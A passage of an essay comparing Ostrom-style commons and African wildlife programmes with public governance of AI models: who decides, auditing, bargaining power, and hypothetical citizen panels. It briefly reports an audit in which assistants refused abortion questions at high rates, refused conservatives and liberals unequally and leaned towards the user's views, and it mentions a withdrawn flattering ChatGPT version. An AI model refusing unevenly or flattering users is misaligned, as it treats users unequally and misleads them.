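Garrido-Merchán's definition of a commons-governed institution also requires a community to set the rules for access, contributions and benefits. The companies that own ChatGPT and Claude set those rules themselves, so neither product qualifies. A model would not qualify either if a company published its weights but kept the training data secret. Garrido-Merchán, following other critics, calls this practice "openwashing". The taxonomy therefore mostly describes alternatives to the large developers, and is less helpful to people who want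 a say in what those developers do.

Garrido-Merchán rates how far institutions have developed in each cell and finds energy and graduated penalties the least developed. For instance, hospitals that train a model together without exchanging patient records can do little to a member that sends corrupted data except expel it. Garrido-Merchán also concludes that institutions last longer when they pool several layers, because a data cooperative with no computing power depends on whoever owns the chips. This conclusion is plausible, but the ratings are one researcher's judgement, and many of the institutions are too new to show whether they will last.

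### What Ostrom's villages had

Users of AI lack some advantages that Ostrom's villagers had. *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*, a Community Data Science Collective blog post about online platforms, identifies three features of the cases in *Governing the Commons*. The same families farmed the same land for generations and expected their children to inherit it, so they had reason to invest in its upkeep. The villagers were fairly alike and depended on one another, so a reputation for honesty was worth having. And Ostrom chose the cases because they had lasted. People online live all over the world, often hide their names and care about the community to very different degrees.

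The complaint about selection applies less to southern Africa, whose record includes failures. But those failures strengthen the rest of the objection. Mahenye and Masoka were small places where people knew their leaders, yet the leaders still took control of the wildlife income. Strangers online would start with fewer defences against such a takeover.

One reply, from *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, is that small and worldwide problems of sharing have the same underlying logic, so the same principles should help with both. Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, concluded that Ostrom's principles transfer fairly well to global resources and to the risks of new technologies, but need some changes.

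The best evidence for both replies is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) reports that concentrations of the chemicals it limits had been rising faster than carbon dioxide and then appeared to stabilise. But the treaty's members were governments, which could make their own companies obey. The treaty therefore shows that large groups can cooperate when their members already have power, which people who fill in a developer's survey lack.

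Dietz and colleagues also list conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern: people can easily monitor its use, conditions change at a moderate pace, users often meet face to face, they can keep outsiders away, and they support enforcement. Few places meet all these conditions, and AI meets hardly any. None of these researchers compares AI with CAMPFIRE or the conservancies, so the comparisons with the wildlife findings that follow are inference.

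### Who decides and who is harmed

A village can list its households, as Chikwarakwara did before it divided its money, but nobody could list everyone a general-purpose model affects. Developers intend such a model for almost any user and purpose, so the people it affects can have only a limited influence on it. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) call this limit a "participatory ceiling" in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*.

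Suresh and colleagues divide AI into three layers. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" consists of tools, standards and rules for one field, such as journalism or medicine. The "surface" is a single use, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. At the surface, the patients and doctors are fairly easy to identify, so they can make real decisions.

Surveying more people does not remove this limit, because people can agree on a word and disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people who all want a truthful model have conflicting ideas of truthfulness, and that they openly disagree about how strict guardrails should be. An average can hide such differences. Before Canada's northern cod collapsed, officials treated several distinct populations as one stock and ignored inshore fishers, who were catching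 smaller and smaller fish.

In the wildlife programmes, groups small enough to meet were the best at controlling their leaders' spending. That finding is of little use for a general AI model, which affects too many people for them all to meet. It still applies to a clinic or school deciding how to use one.

AI also differs from wildlife in where the harm can fall. Murphree wanted villages to decide about wildlife because they would suffer from their own bad decisions. A scammer can gain from emails written with a chatbot, while the victim may live in another country and never have used one. Dietz and colleagues count this separation of cause and damage among the main difficulties of governing resources on a large scale. It weakens the case for letting users decide alone and supports outside limits like those an elephant corridor needs. Data centres are an exception, because their noise and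 water use affect the people who live nearby.

### Leaving and finding out

Chatbot users have much less to fear from complaining than Mahenye's farmers had, and they can switch to a competitor the same day. Dependence was found to protect bad leaders, but these users' independence has the opposite effect, because they can leave a badly run AI company. This doesn't apply to employees whose manager chooses the software.

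People who can easily leave a service have less reason to help improve its rules. Their leaving can also distort surveys. Suppose 30 of 100 users dislike a new rule and ten of them leave. A survey of the remaining 90 would find 20 opponents, and the company could report that opposition had fallen from 30% to 22%.

Breaches are harder for AI users to see than they were for Mahenye's residents, who knew their bylaws well. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how six AI systems answered users with different politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT refused to answer 7% of the time, while the other five refused between 76% and 100% of the time. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives significantly more often than liberals, while Claude answered conservatives more often. When the systems answered, all except Google's Gemma leaned towards the user's position. A conservative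 whom GPT refuses cannot tell from that conversation whether it would have answered a liberal.

Training members to read the accounts worked well in Luangwa, but it would help a chatbot's users less, because each sees only their own conversations. Outside checks are easier with AI. An auditor in Mahenye had to travel there and trace the payments, but a tester can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times a day from anywhere.

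### Speed and bargaining power

AI developers change their rules and products far more often than conservancies hold general meetings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new model on 9 July and changes to the Model Spec on 18 August. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would not publish a blog post for every update. Anthropic regularly revises the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution does not settle who must approve changes to it.

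Snohomish County's assembly reported about a year after the council voted to use the process. A public body working at that pace would often be judging rules the AI company had already replaced, so a yearly meeting, though a reasonable safeguard for a conservancy, would be a weak one for AI.

Speed also makes many mistakes easier to correct. If a conservancy lets farmers plough up an elephant corridor, the elephants may never come back, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT after about a week. One argument for expert control of wildlife is that a community's mistakes can be permanent. That argument is much weaker for a chatbot's default settings, but it still holds for the release of model weights, which a company cannot take back.

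The most damaging difference is that the public has less bargaining power with AI companies than villagers have with safari companies and the state. A safari company needs the village's land, and the state needs residents not to poach on it. An authority can benefit from sharing decisions because people tend to follow rules they helped make. Dietz and colleagues report that in Maine, lobster fishers complied with rules they had shaped, while many ground-fish crews ignored rules that officials had based on models the fishers did not believe. An AI company needs much less cooperation from the public, and because it has to obey new rules itself, it gains less by letting others write them.

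Users supply subscriptions, ratings and text, but the company can replace any one user. They might have more influence if they pooled their data. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the eight principles into guidance for groups that share data, including who may use the data, whether contributors benefit and who settles disputes. Garrido-Merchán adds that openly licensed data is becoming scarcer as owners restrict its use in training, which should make a well-run pool more valuable. Users would have to bargain early, though, because a developer that has already trained on their writing needs their permission less. Except for towns that control land or power for data centres, the public has much less to withhold than a village does, so its refusal has less effect.

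### A panel on political persuasion

Suppose a developer asks 100 people, chosen by lottery, to set its chatbot's default for political persuasion. A user wants a letter to voters about a new local tax and has not said what kind. The panel has three options:

- Balanced: the letter gives the arguments on both sides.
- One-sided: the letter argues for the user's side, in a form that could go to anyone.
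- Tailored: each letter also suits its reader, for example by playing on a pensioner's fear of losing their home.

Developers already make such choices. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic instructs Claude to refrain from persuasive rhetoric and to avoid unsolicited political opinions. OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 study wanted more tailored content, according to a commercial summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, so a panel that chose tailored letters might find that OpenAI had already ruled them out.

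Murphree's principle would give the decision to the people who live with its results, most of whom are not the users. Suppose five campaign workers use AI to send tailored letters about a proposed tax to a million voters, and one in 200 switches sides. Those 5,000 switchers move the margin by 10,000 votes, because each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The result applies to everyone in the district, including people who received no letter.

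The nearest equivalent to the village is the electorate, and each country could have its own panel and default. But a campaign could still use a downloaded model that no panel governed. The right to keep the income, which Murphree thought essential, has no equivalent, because users' fees go to the company.

Luangwa's villages used open accounts to check spending against budgets. Testers could check the chatbot in much the same way, by comparing its behaviour with the panel's default every week. They might request 1,000 letters for the tax and 1,000 against it. If the chatbot refused 6% of one kind and 18% of the other, the company should explain the difference to the panel. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI runs on its own models, but a company that tests itself is much like a committee that audits its own books. Tests also cannot show how people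 use the chatbot. Conversations are private, so the panel would have to trust the company's figures on how many campaign letters the chatbot had written.

A power to refuse fits AI less well. If the panel rejected a company proposal to switch from balanced to one-sided letters, the default would stay balanced. But if users could override the default, as they can most of OpenAI's, a campaign could still get a one-sided letter by explicitly asking for one. This would be like a ward closing its land to hunters but admitting any who asked. To stop tailored letters altogether, the panel would need power over the hard rules, which OpenAI is less willing to change at the public's request.

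An independent support body could brief the members, run the tests and pay for their time. It would need money that the company could not take back, like the trust Meta set up for its Oversight Board. It would also be expensive. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a voice-based crisis reporting system in Malawi, designed so that community councils oversee its data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants there cost more than a typical AI development budget. Members would also have limited time and attention. If the company revised the default four times a year and each review took ten hours, the 100 members would spend 4,000 hours a year on a single setting.

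The support body would not be paying the company, so it would also lack the leverage that Luangwa's project had over the villages. A regulator with the power to fine the company would be the closest substitute, but a legislature would have to create that power.

### A county's choice of AI system

Suppose a county with 800,000 residents is deciding whether its housing office may use an AI system to sort applications for aid. This is a surface decision in the terms Suresh and colleagues use, and Murphree's principle fits it much better. Residents pay for the system, live with its mistakes and elect the council that buys it. But they do not share the mistakes equally. If 2,000 people apply for aid, they make up 0.25% of the population, and voters could ignore them in a countywide vote much as a village meeting can ignore the few families who lose cattle to lions. The county could reserve places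 for applicants on whatever body makes the decision.

The county could publish how often the system was wrong, for which groups, and how often staff overruled it. It would have to write this into the contract, because the company might otherwise treat the figures as confidential. The county could also refuse the system, and staff would go on sorting applications by hand. Refusal would be harder later. The company might replace the model behind the system, so that residents who approved one version in March were living with another by October. A contract could require the county's consent for each replacement, or expire after a year unless the council renewed it.

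Without such terms, communities would probably lose control. The OECD article cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which consulted people only on narrow details of implementation. It also reports, from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, that even highly participatory projects often hand authority back to the builders or sponsors after launch.

One county could hardly afford its own support body. Setting aside 2% of a US$500,000 contract would give it US$10,000, which would not pay for much testing. If twenty counties did the same, they would have US$200,000 and could test the system once for all of them. This resembles the shared subfloor that Suresh and colleagues propose for each field. The counties could also bargain together over terms, which a single ward under CAMPFIRE cannot do, but the company would still decide how the underlying model behaves.
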